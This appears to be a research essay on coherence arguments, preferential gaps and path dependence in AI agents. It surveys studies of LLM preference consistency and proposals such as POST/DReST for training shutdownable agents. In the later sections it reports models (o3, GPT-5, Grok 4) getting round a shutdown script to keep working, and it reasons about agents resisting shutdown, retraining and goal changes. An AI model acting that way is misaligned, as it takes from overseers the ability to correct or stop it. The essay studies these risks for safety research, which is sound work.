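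Some questions compared two bundles of goods, neither of which was better item by item. All four models almost always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even if it contained only that item and the other contained 20. When the researchers offered "not enough information" as an answer in another test, Gemini recognised more of the pairs that it couldn't rank, but Claude also began to give this answer for pairs that it could have ranked. These results don't show whether the models have gaps in their own preferences, but they suggest that simply asking the models is not a reliable way to find out.

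### The same question in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's utilities changed little when they translated the questions, added typos or relabelled the options. Putting the questions after long software engineering logs also made little difference to the utilities of GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini.

The task a model is doing matters more. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, and made over 1.2 million choices in total.

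In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as "vibes" and life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers compared the model's choices across every pair of tasks, and they found significant differences in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most, with differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B had the fewest, with 15.

In a second experiment, the models' broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same across tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated two lives in one region as equal to one life in another, a change of that size would shift the ratio from two to one to either about five to one or about 0.8 to one.

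This is strong evidence against a single utility function that ignores the task, but it isn't evidence of path dependence, because the researchers supplied the task and nothing depended on what the model had done before. A model writing a Reddit post may choose whatever suits Reddit, as a person might. We could then describe it as having stable preferences over combinations of outcome and task.

A model's answers can also depend on the form of the question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one utility function measured in dollars fits a model's answers to every form of question, and concludes that the answers are inconsistent.

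### Cycles that independent noise can't explain

Fitting a distribution of utilities assumes that every inconsistency is random noise around a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The oldest, Qwen 2.5, dates from 2024, and the newest, such as Gemma 4, from 2026.

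The models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings, with random labels for the items.

If a model's choices come from a single ranking with independent noise, they should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that chooses X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time should choose X over Z at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of this condition, and in nearly every case the shortfall was larger than noise alone would produce. It was still significant for every model and task when they looked at one wording and one order at a time.

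OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then tried describing each model as a mixture of several rankings, one of which it picks at random for each choice. They estimated an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight. For the car dilemmas, this number ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. One ranking was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, so a mixture can't fully explain the violations they found.

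A model does not necessarily have several sets of values just because its choices take several rankings to describe. It took almost five rankings to describe how OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of American cities, even though that question has a right answer. The model may have been guessing in several different ways.

The mixture resembles Wentworth's committee, but lacks the vetoes that protect the committee from money pumps. If a random member decides each trade, the member who likes mushrooms may pay a dollar to swap pepperoni for mushroom, and the member who likes pepperoni may later pay a dollar to swap back.

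### Gap, indifference or noise?

To look for a preferential gap in a model's choices, we need three comparisons. Take Thornley's egg (A), album (B) and egg plus a dollar (A⁺), and suppose a model chooses A over B half the time. The other two comparisons then depend on the reason:

| Reason for the even split | Chooses A⁺ over A | Chooses A⁺ over B |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Always | Always |
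| Independent noise in each utility | Slightly over half the time | Slightly over half the time |
| Preferential gap, with arbitrary choices | Always | About half the time |
| A random ranking for each choice | Always | About half the time |

To show that a model has a preferential gap, we have to show both that a dollar fails to settle its choice between the egg and the album and that it reliably takes the dollar when everything else is equal. Without the second result, noise could be hiding the effect of the dollar. A model that behaves in both ways violates strong stochastic transitivity, so some of the violations that Chawla and colleagues found could come from preferential gaps.

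The last two rows are identical because a mixture of egg lovers and album lovers would also always take the extra dollar. Offering swaps could tell them apart. An agent with a gap and a habit of keeping what it has would refuse to swap either the egg or the album for the other. An agent that picks a random ranking each time would accept about half of these swaps, and would sometimes pay to make one.

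Ignorance is another possible explanation. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), which calls the sweetening test the "small improvement test", mentions a minority view that hard choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better.

None of these experiments includes all three comparisons with a slight improvement. The closest is in *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), which adapts outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. For each outcome, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write three progressively less attractive versions and three progressively more attractive ones. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 of these sets of seven, each including the original outcome. The models being tested then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each.

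As an outcome improves, a model should never choose it less often over the same alternative. Ajayi and colleagues counted how many of the 3,000 series of seven choice rates met this condition for each model. These are the results for the GPT-5.4 family, released in 2026:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
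| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped more than size did, but even with reasoning, the full-sized model failed more than 40% of the time. The test is strict, since one small dip fails a series, but this failure rate is still hard to reconcile with the near absence of cycles in *Utility Engineering*.

A preferential gap wouldn't cause a failure, however. An indifferent model might choose the seven versions at rates of 0, 0, 0, 50%, 100%, 100% and 100%, and a model with a gap might choose them at rates of 0, 0, 50%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. Both series pass because the rates never fall from one version to the next.

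The data could still help find gaps, because Ajayi and colleagues also had models compare the steps of each ladder with each other. Someone could look for cases where a model reliably prefers each of three steps to the one below, yet splits evenly between each of them and the same alternative. The steps are larger than a dollar, so the search would miss narrow gaps.

### Holding on to a first answer

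A language model's past can affect its next answer only if some record of it remains. In an ordinary conversation, that record is the text so far, including the model's own answers, so any dependence on history is dependence on the prompt. The text is part of what the first section called the full state, and an observer who looks only at the latest question misses the rest of the text. To detect dependence on history, we have to change what the prompt records about the model's earlier choices and keep everything else the same.

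In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from 2025, on 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. After the model answered, a second prompt gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

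| Condition | Changed its answer when the first was hidden | Changed its answer when the first was shown |
|---|---|---|
| All types of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Advice to switch | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with their latitudes in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

When the advice was blank and the first answer was visible, the model always kept that answer. But when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the first answer to another model, showing it made no significant difference. So the model wasn't simply anchoring on whatever answer was in the prompt.

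The model wasn't just copying its earlier answer either. In an easier test, it had to pick which of two numbers was even. When its first answer was visible, the model changed it 8.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped in the wrong answer and presented it as the model's own, the model changed it 74.5% of the time.

With blank advice and its first answer hidden, the model's final confidence almost exactly matched that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Showing the answer raised its confidence to 21 percentage points above the ideal. The first answer's value as evidence doesn't justify this increase, because the model had already used whatever information it had to give that answer.

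GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, also held on to answers they could see. Kumaran and colleagues tested them on fewer questions, with 150 per condition for o1-preview.

This behaviour resembles the clinging agent's, with good advice in place of money, because the model changed its answer more often when the advice was more accurate. But the questions have right answers, so the model is clinging to a belief rather than a preference, and it might still readily swap one pizza for another.

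To test preferences in this way, we could copy Knetsch's experiment with mugs and chocolate bars. We would tell a model in some conversations that it has the mug and in others that it has the chocolate, then offer a swap. We could also let the model earn or choose the item, since Gemma's attachment depended on the answer being its own. Offering a penny for each swap would show whether the model has a gap or is indifferent.

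*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) studies a related bias, loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. In one experiment, ChatGPT-4o received the text of three meta-analyses on loss aversion before making choices in 400 separate sessions, 100 for each of four conditions. Loss aversion could make an agent reluctant to give up what it has. But a model might show loss aversion when choosing between gambles without favoring whichever of two goods it was given.

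### Scatter on long tasks

A model answering a questionnaire makes one or two choices that change nothing, whereas a model fixing a program may take many steps, each of which affects the next. We can't assume that a model's questionnaire answers will predict what it does in the longer task. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute raise the related problem that earlier studies usually told models to act in a particular way, so it was unclear whether the models were acting on preferences or following instructions.

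Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead look at how models fail. They asked whether capable models fail in the same way each time, as they would if they steadily pursued a wrong goal, or in different ways. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times in most experiments and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of the total error.

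One of their tests was SWE-bench, in which models fix problems in real software and unit tests check the result. Suppose a model passes a unit test with probability p. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, its mean squared error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p), so the share of the error due to variance is p. The error is all bias on a test the model always fails, and 90% variance on a test it fails one time in ten.

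Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025, on tasks that included questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain this. Among attempts at the same question or task, those longer than the median had a larger share of variance than the shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

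Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. The share of errors that came from variance fell with size on easy general knowledge questions, but stayed the same or grew on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, bias doesn't always come from a wrong goal, since a model that has learned a false fact will also give the same wrong answer each time. Second, the tasks had clear right answers, which the researchers think training had rewarded more or less correctly. They warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds.

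We also can't tell from the variance between attempts whether an agent is erratic *within* an attempt. Suppose an agent can repair a program in two ways, only one of which passes the tests. One agent picks a repair at random at the start and never reconsiders. Another keeps switching between the repairs at random and is equally likely to end with either. Both pass half the time, so half of each agent's error comes from variance, but only the first agent's final choice depends on its first step.

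We could distinguish them by stopping each attempt halfway, copying everything the agent has done so far, and letting it finish many times from that point. The variance then splits into two parts:

variance = variance between the averages for different halfway points + average variance among attempts from the same halfway point

For the first agent, the first part is 0.25 and the second is zero, and for the second agent it's the other way round. A large first part would show that early steps matter, but not why. The agent may be sticking to its first choice even though it could easily switch, or it may have made an early mistake that it can no longer undo.

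## What do coherence arguments predict about advanced AI?

Coherence arguments give us some reason to expect capable AI systems to waste little. They give us much less reason to expect those systems to gather resources or resist shutdown, because that depends on their preferences. Path dependence breaks one step in the argument for those predictions, from avoiding waste to maximizing expected utility. This is only partly reassuring, since an agent with gaps in its preferences still pursues anything that all its utility functions favour.

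### From avoiding waste to resisting shutdown

Omohundro's 2007 paper tried to show that agents without vulnerabilities maximize expected utility. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also lists him, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Soares and his colleagues, as a source of the argument that AI systems would protect themselves. If we add Yudkowsky's claim that strong optimization removes incoherence, the whole argument is:

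1. Capable AI systems stop following dominated strategies, either because they repair themselves or because training removes the waste.
2. An agent that follows no dominated strategies maximizes the expected value of some utility function.
3. For most utility functions, an agent does better if it has more resources, stays switched on and keeps its present goals.
4. So capable AI systems will tend to gather resources, and to resist shutdown and changes to their goals.

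Path dependence casts doubt on the second premise, because an agent that follows Thornley's Caprice Rule can avoid every dominated strategy it can foresee and still have a preferential gap between two options.

Yudkowsky's own claim, which Richard Ngo quotes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, is more careful than the list. He argues that strong and general enough optimization should remove any incoherence that people can easily predict, so we shouldn't expect to name in advance a way in which the resulting agent will be incoherent. On this view, the pizza agent won't keep refusing two free cents, because that refusal is easy to predict. But Yudkowsky starts from the claim that violations of coherence correspond to destructive or dominated behaviour. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule violates Completeness without behaving in either way, so the optimization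 would have nothing to remove.

Soares would say that a system capable enough to be dangerous won't pass up free gains. That seems right, but it supports the first premise and not the second, because an agent that follows the Caprice Rule also takes the gains it can foresee. The philosopher Adam Bales examines whether AI will avoid exploitation at all. Thorstad cites his paper for challenges to treating AI systems as goal-maximizers.

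### Does coherence predict anything?

Shah and Ngo object that even if we know a capable system maximizes expected utility, we can't predict from that how it will behave. As Katja Grace of AI Impacts reconstructs Shah's reasoning, any behaviour maximizes some utility function over histories, so learning that a system maximizes expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour. If we call a system "goal-directed" just because it's coherent, we can't infer from the label that it's dangerous.

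Ngo adds that we may want to give AI systems goals about whole histories, such as the limits on time and resources in Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services. He would stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and ask instead whether a system seems goal-directed, accepting that this is a subjective judgment.

Grace replies that coherence can matter without ruling anything out, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely. She also distinguishes how a system looks from what happens inside it. Imagine two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the car, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but we'd expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument. (The arguing couple is a committee in Wentworth's sense, since each has vetoed the other's trip.)

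Similarly, suppose an AI assistant buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for limiting you to evenings, so you pay $6 for no more than you had at $5. We could invent a utility function that fits these purchases, but if the assistant actually wants you to have gym access and money, it has a reason to change. Grace expects such changes to make systems less wasteful and therefore more goal-directed, not to produce many that only want to twitch.

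One of Grace's examples is close to a preferential gap. A creature is indifferent to buying red balls at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls. Grace expects it to settle on a price of about 12, not to develop an unrelated desire. But the pressure she describes acts on waste, so the creature needs to settle only if its trades lose it something, for instance if it buys red balls for 15 blue balls and sells them for 10. If it buys only at 10 or less and sells only at 15 or more, it is as safe from such losses as the clinging agent. Under the Caprice Rule, it could also take any gains it foresees and still keep its range of prices.

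An agent that is already coherent can still face pressure to change from its owner. Suppose you won't pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. According to Grace, the AI is under no internal pressure to change, but you have a good reason to change it. This pushes the AI towards your preferences, whether or not they are complete.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the force for coherence is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists what has to happen before an agent makes itself more coherent. The agent has to notice the problem, and the likely loss has to be large enough to be worth fixing. The agent must also treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing money is fine, and be able to alter its own preferences. Humans have had hundreds of thousands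 of years to become coherent, and many of us still make the common choices in Allais's problem. Grace notes that this is weak evidence about AI, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took evolution far longer.

### Would trained minds become coherent?

The LessWrong author DragonGod doubts that the force has much effect on minds produced by training. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* calls a system strongly coherent if we can describe its decisions well as maximizing a single fixed utility function over states. Humans and other animals aren't strongly coherent. Evolution selected mammals for passing on their genes, but they came to value play, friendship and love for their own sake.

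DragonGod prefers shard theory, in which values are influences on decisions that are active in particular contexts and are strengthened or weakened by rewards. A mind like this could easily be path-dependent in the same way as the traveller, since its past rewards would affect which value determines its choice in a given situation. DragonGod describes the whole argument as low-confidence speculation.

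One commenter accepted most of this picture but still expected agents to become more coherent. Through learning, the influences within an agent would stop interfering with each other, and the agent would resolve conflicts about the things it cares about most. It wouldn't become a utility maximizer in every context, because that would mean changing itself in ways that go against its present preferences.

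Others argued that it doesn't matter much whether trained minds are strongly coherent, because they could build something that is. In principle, we can wrap any mind in a loop that proposes plans, scores them and carries out the best one. DragonGod replied to one of them that nobody knows how to design a capable system directly, and that we can only find one through a search process such as training. The commenter answered that people might learn how to design one directly in five years, and AI systems might learn sooner.

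I think this is the best reply to DragonGod, but it's no longer really a coherence argument. It predicts that somebody will choose to build a strong optimizer, for reasons such as competition, not that waste will turn existing systems into one. If the builder is a committee, each member must also expect the successor to serve them at least as well as the committee does.

Another commenter expected reinforcement learning to give language models sharper and narrower goals than learning to predict text does. Text prediction gives a model feedback on every word, which leaves little room for a narrow goal, while reinforcement learning rewards fewer things.

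### Why would a utility maximizer resist shutdown?

The third premise of the original argument is instrumental convergence. In Bostrom's version, some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Self-preservation is one, since an agent that has been shut down usually can't do much to achieve its goals.

Thorstad thinks the argument needs much stronger premises to show that we couldn't shut down an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. An agent can have many goals, possibly including respect for what people want, so staying on could serve most of its goals and still be worse overall. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so an agent with those goals has a reason to accept a shutdown that prevents one.

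There is some evidence that current systems resist shutdown. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When they were also instructed to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%.

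A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. This suggests the models were mostly trying to finish the task they had been given. The study used a single task in which nobody could be seriously harmed, so it provides little evidence about what would happen in a catastrophe.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue mathematically that a trained agent can be likely to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent reaches a new state where it can shut down or go on to other states it hasn't seen before. If a reward function fits the agent's training and makes shutting down the best choice, we can swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for another unseen state that the agent could keep returning to. The new function fits the training just as well, since training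 covered neither state, but a patient enough agent would now stay on. If there are n such states, each function that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the functions favour staying on, which is 90% if n is 9.

Thorstad objects to treating all these functions as equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour one in a new situation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Knowing what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values doesn't tell us much about what the agent will do with its actual values.

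### What changes if the system is a committee?

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has a reward function and therefore has no preferential gaps. Agents with gaps may still gather resources, protect their goals and resist shutdown, but we have to examine each of these behaviors separately.

**Resources.** If every member of a committee prefers more resources, so does the committee. The pizza agent's two members disagree about toppings, but both like money, so the agent will take an opportunity to earn some. Changing how the committee makes decisions doesn't change this, because if every member prefers one option to another, any weighted sum of their utilities is higher for that option too. But if one member wants to keep a forest that the others would clear for a data centre, the committee has a gap between the two options. If it sticks with what it has, the forest survives, but under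 the Caprice Rule it may choose either option.

Ngo agrees that a very capable AI would want to keep its utility function. The better an agent is at achieving its goals, the more it would lose, by its present standards, if those goals changed. A committee has similar reasons to resist changes to its preferences, since John would veto a proposal to replace his ranking of pizzas with David's. It has less reason to object if someone fills a gap in its preferences, since it may already find the resulting choices acceptable.

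The traveller, who may pay at home for a ticket he can't change, has more reason to protect his goals than an agent with stable preferences does. An AI system with preferences like the traveller's might try to stop its later self from changing course, even if nobody else was trying to change its goals.

**Shutdown.** If we accept Krakovna and Kramar's 90% figure and each of ten committee members independently has that chance of favouring staying on, all ten agree only about 35% of the time. Real members' goals probably wouldn't be independent, which would make agreement more likely. Without agreement, the committee usually has a preferential gap between staying on and shutting down, which doesn't guarantee that it will comply with shutdown.

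Suppose one member of a two-member committee would pay $5 to avoid shutdown and the other would pay $3. If avoiding it costs the committee $2, they agree to pay. If it costs $4.50, they disagree. A rule to keep what you have doesn't settle the disagreement, because the committee must either give up the money or be shut down. It will accept shutdown if the rule favors keeping the money, but pay if the rule favors staying on. A utility maximizer that gave the two members equal weight would pay at most $4, so this path-dependent agent could be harder to shut down.

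Some path-dependent agents don't have gaps. The delivery robot that remembers which bridge is closed maximizes expected utility, so its path dependence doesn't weaken the case that it would resist shutdown. An agent that cares about keeping its promises can also maximize expected utility over histories. If it has promised to shut down when asked, and cares enough about that promise, it will comply. The content of this agent's preferences protects us, as we would expect from Shah and Ngo's objection.

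### Using gaps to keep the off switch working

Thornley would train gaps into AI systems on purpose. His starting point is a theorem about an agent that can affect whether someone presses its shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone will press it with probability g. The agent can interfere to reduce this probability to f. Let P be what the agent expects if someone presses the button, and U what it expects if nobody does. It is choosing between these two lotteries:

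- Leave the button alone: {gP, (1−g)U}
- Interfere: {fP, (1−f)U}

If the agent prefers U to P, it also prefers the lottery that makes U more likely, so it interferes. If it prefers P to U, it tries to get someone to press the button. The theorem assumes that the agent reasons backwards from its later choices and doesn't care about interfering in itself. Under these assumptions, the agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between P and U. With complete preferences, it would have to be exactly indifferent, and a slight improvement to either would make it start interfering.

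Thorstad objects that the theorem ignores what the agent learns when someone asks it to shut down. His dog would rather eat something than not eat it, but drops it when asked. An AI that respects people's wishes may behave similarly, or it may take the request as evidence that continuing would be dangerous. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences but can still block or cause its own shutdown. Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where we have failed to produce an AI that cares what we want.

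In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025, last revised July 2026), Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the agent's life up to shutdown. The agent can prefer one life to another of the same length, but it never has a preference between lives of different lengths, however much either is improved. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between two options chooses between them at random.

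We can describe such an agent as a committee of two. Both members rank lives of the same length identically, but one puts every long life above every short one and the other does the opposite. This isn't enough to make the agent safe, as we can see from a question that researchers later used to test language models. A model is writing a speech for a mayor, and the speech will get a score out of 10. The model can spend time on making an early shutdown less likely, but the speech will suffer:

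| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Influence it | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

Suppose each committee member adds 20 points for its favourite length. Influencing the shutdown then gives the member who likes long lives 6.5 more points and the other member 5.5 fewer. The committee therefore has a preferential gap between the two options and might choose either.

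Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a stronger property, which he calls Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximizes expected utility but ignores the probabilities of different lengths of life. It behaves as though it were certain it couldn't affect when it shuts down. In the speech example, influencing the shutdown would lower its score by one point however long it lived, so it refuses, even though influencing the shutdown would raise its expected score.

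### Training agents to be neutral

The training method is a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same game several times, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length. If it picks up a coin worth c in round i, its reward is

λ^(n − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose its current length, and k is the number of lengths available. Dividing by m, the most coins the agent could collect in a life of that length, removes the advantage of living longer to collect more.

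Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.81, and the agent always collects all it can. It gets 1 in the first round, then 0.9 in the second if it chooses the same length or about 1.11 if it switches. The rounds look identical to the agent, so it can't plan to switch. Always choosing the same length gives 1.9 in total, while choosing at random gives about 2.01 on average. If the agent could remember its first choice, it could switch every time and do even better, so the method has to hide the agent's past from it to make it choose randomly.

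Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this with simple agents collecting coins on small grids. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks and language models. They measure neutrality by how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

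With two lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each with equal probability and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

Cullen and colleagues tested their agents on new grids. Those trained with DReST scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, depending on the training algorithm, while those trained the ordinary way scored 0. The DReST agents were also more useful, scoring 0.74 with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for ordinary training. Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected the gain in usefulness, and they suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

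In the latest results, they also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 2,048 training questions offered a good and a bad result for both a short and a long life. The tests used 500 similar questions about new tasks, and another 500 like the one about the mayor's speech. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
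|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of questions where paying was the likeliest answer | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The third row matters most, because the models were never trained on choices between different chances of shutdown. Their training carried over to these choices, and Qwen's answers to other questions suggest that it wasn't just choosing more randomly. It favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score at both lengths, and was close to indifferent when this merely didn't lower its score. Llama, by contrast, was reluctant to influence shutdown even when this improved its score at both lengths. In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.2-3B influenced a human overseer to get a longer life 47% of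 the time with DReST, down from 91%.

A truly neutral agent would never pay, but Qwen gave paying a probability of about 0.3. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns. Cullen and colleagues plan to test larger agents on more realistic tasks.

### What neutrality costs and what it leaves open

Thorstad thinks agents made safe in this way would perform much worse. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short life, or press a button to get a longer life in which it can collect 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100 coins, while a neutral agent chooses at random and averages 50.5. Both still get a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, which they acknowledge differs from the ordinary meaning of "usefulness".

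In most real situations, no option would guarantee how long the agent runs, so a neutral agent wouldn't have to toss a coin like this. It would still sometimes do too little to stay running. For example, if running out of battery counts as shutdown, a neutral delivery robot won't spend a minute charging to finish its round. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, and Cullen and colleagues intend to test this.

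Neutrality also doesn't rule out resisting shutdown when the agent gives up nothing by resisting, or when resistance is a side effect of something the agent wants no matter how long it runs. A neutral agent can still do harm if it's misaligned. If it wants paperclips, it will still try to make them by whatever means work, and the proposal relies on people noticing the harm and shutting it down. Thornley accepts that it's hard to ensure neutral agents always build successors that allow shutdown, though exact copies would be as neutral as the original.

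The most serious worry is that the agent has no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences, so it may not mind coming to prefer long lives. I think neutrality gives a partial answer. Suppose the agent knows it will face the choice about the mayor's speech. If it stays neutral, it will score 4 or 9, depending on how long it lives. If it has come to prefer long lives by then, it will give up a point to influence the shutdown and score 3 or 8. Staying neutral is better at both lengths, so a neutral agent that plans ahead will refuse the change. This argument doesn't help if the new preference would affect only choices where influencing the shutdown loses no points, or if further training changes the agent before it can foresee the effect.

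By the same reasoning, a neutral agent has a motive to protect its other goals. If developers want to retrain a paperclip-maker to make staples, it will expect retraining to lead to fewer paperclips for every possible lifespan, and it may use resources to stop them. The developers could shut it down before retraining it, since it won't use resources to avoid shutdown, but this works only if the agent doesn't care how many paperclips exist after shutdown.
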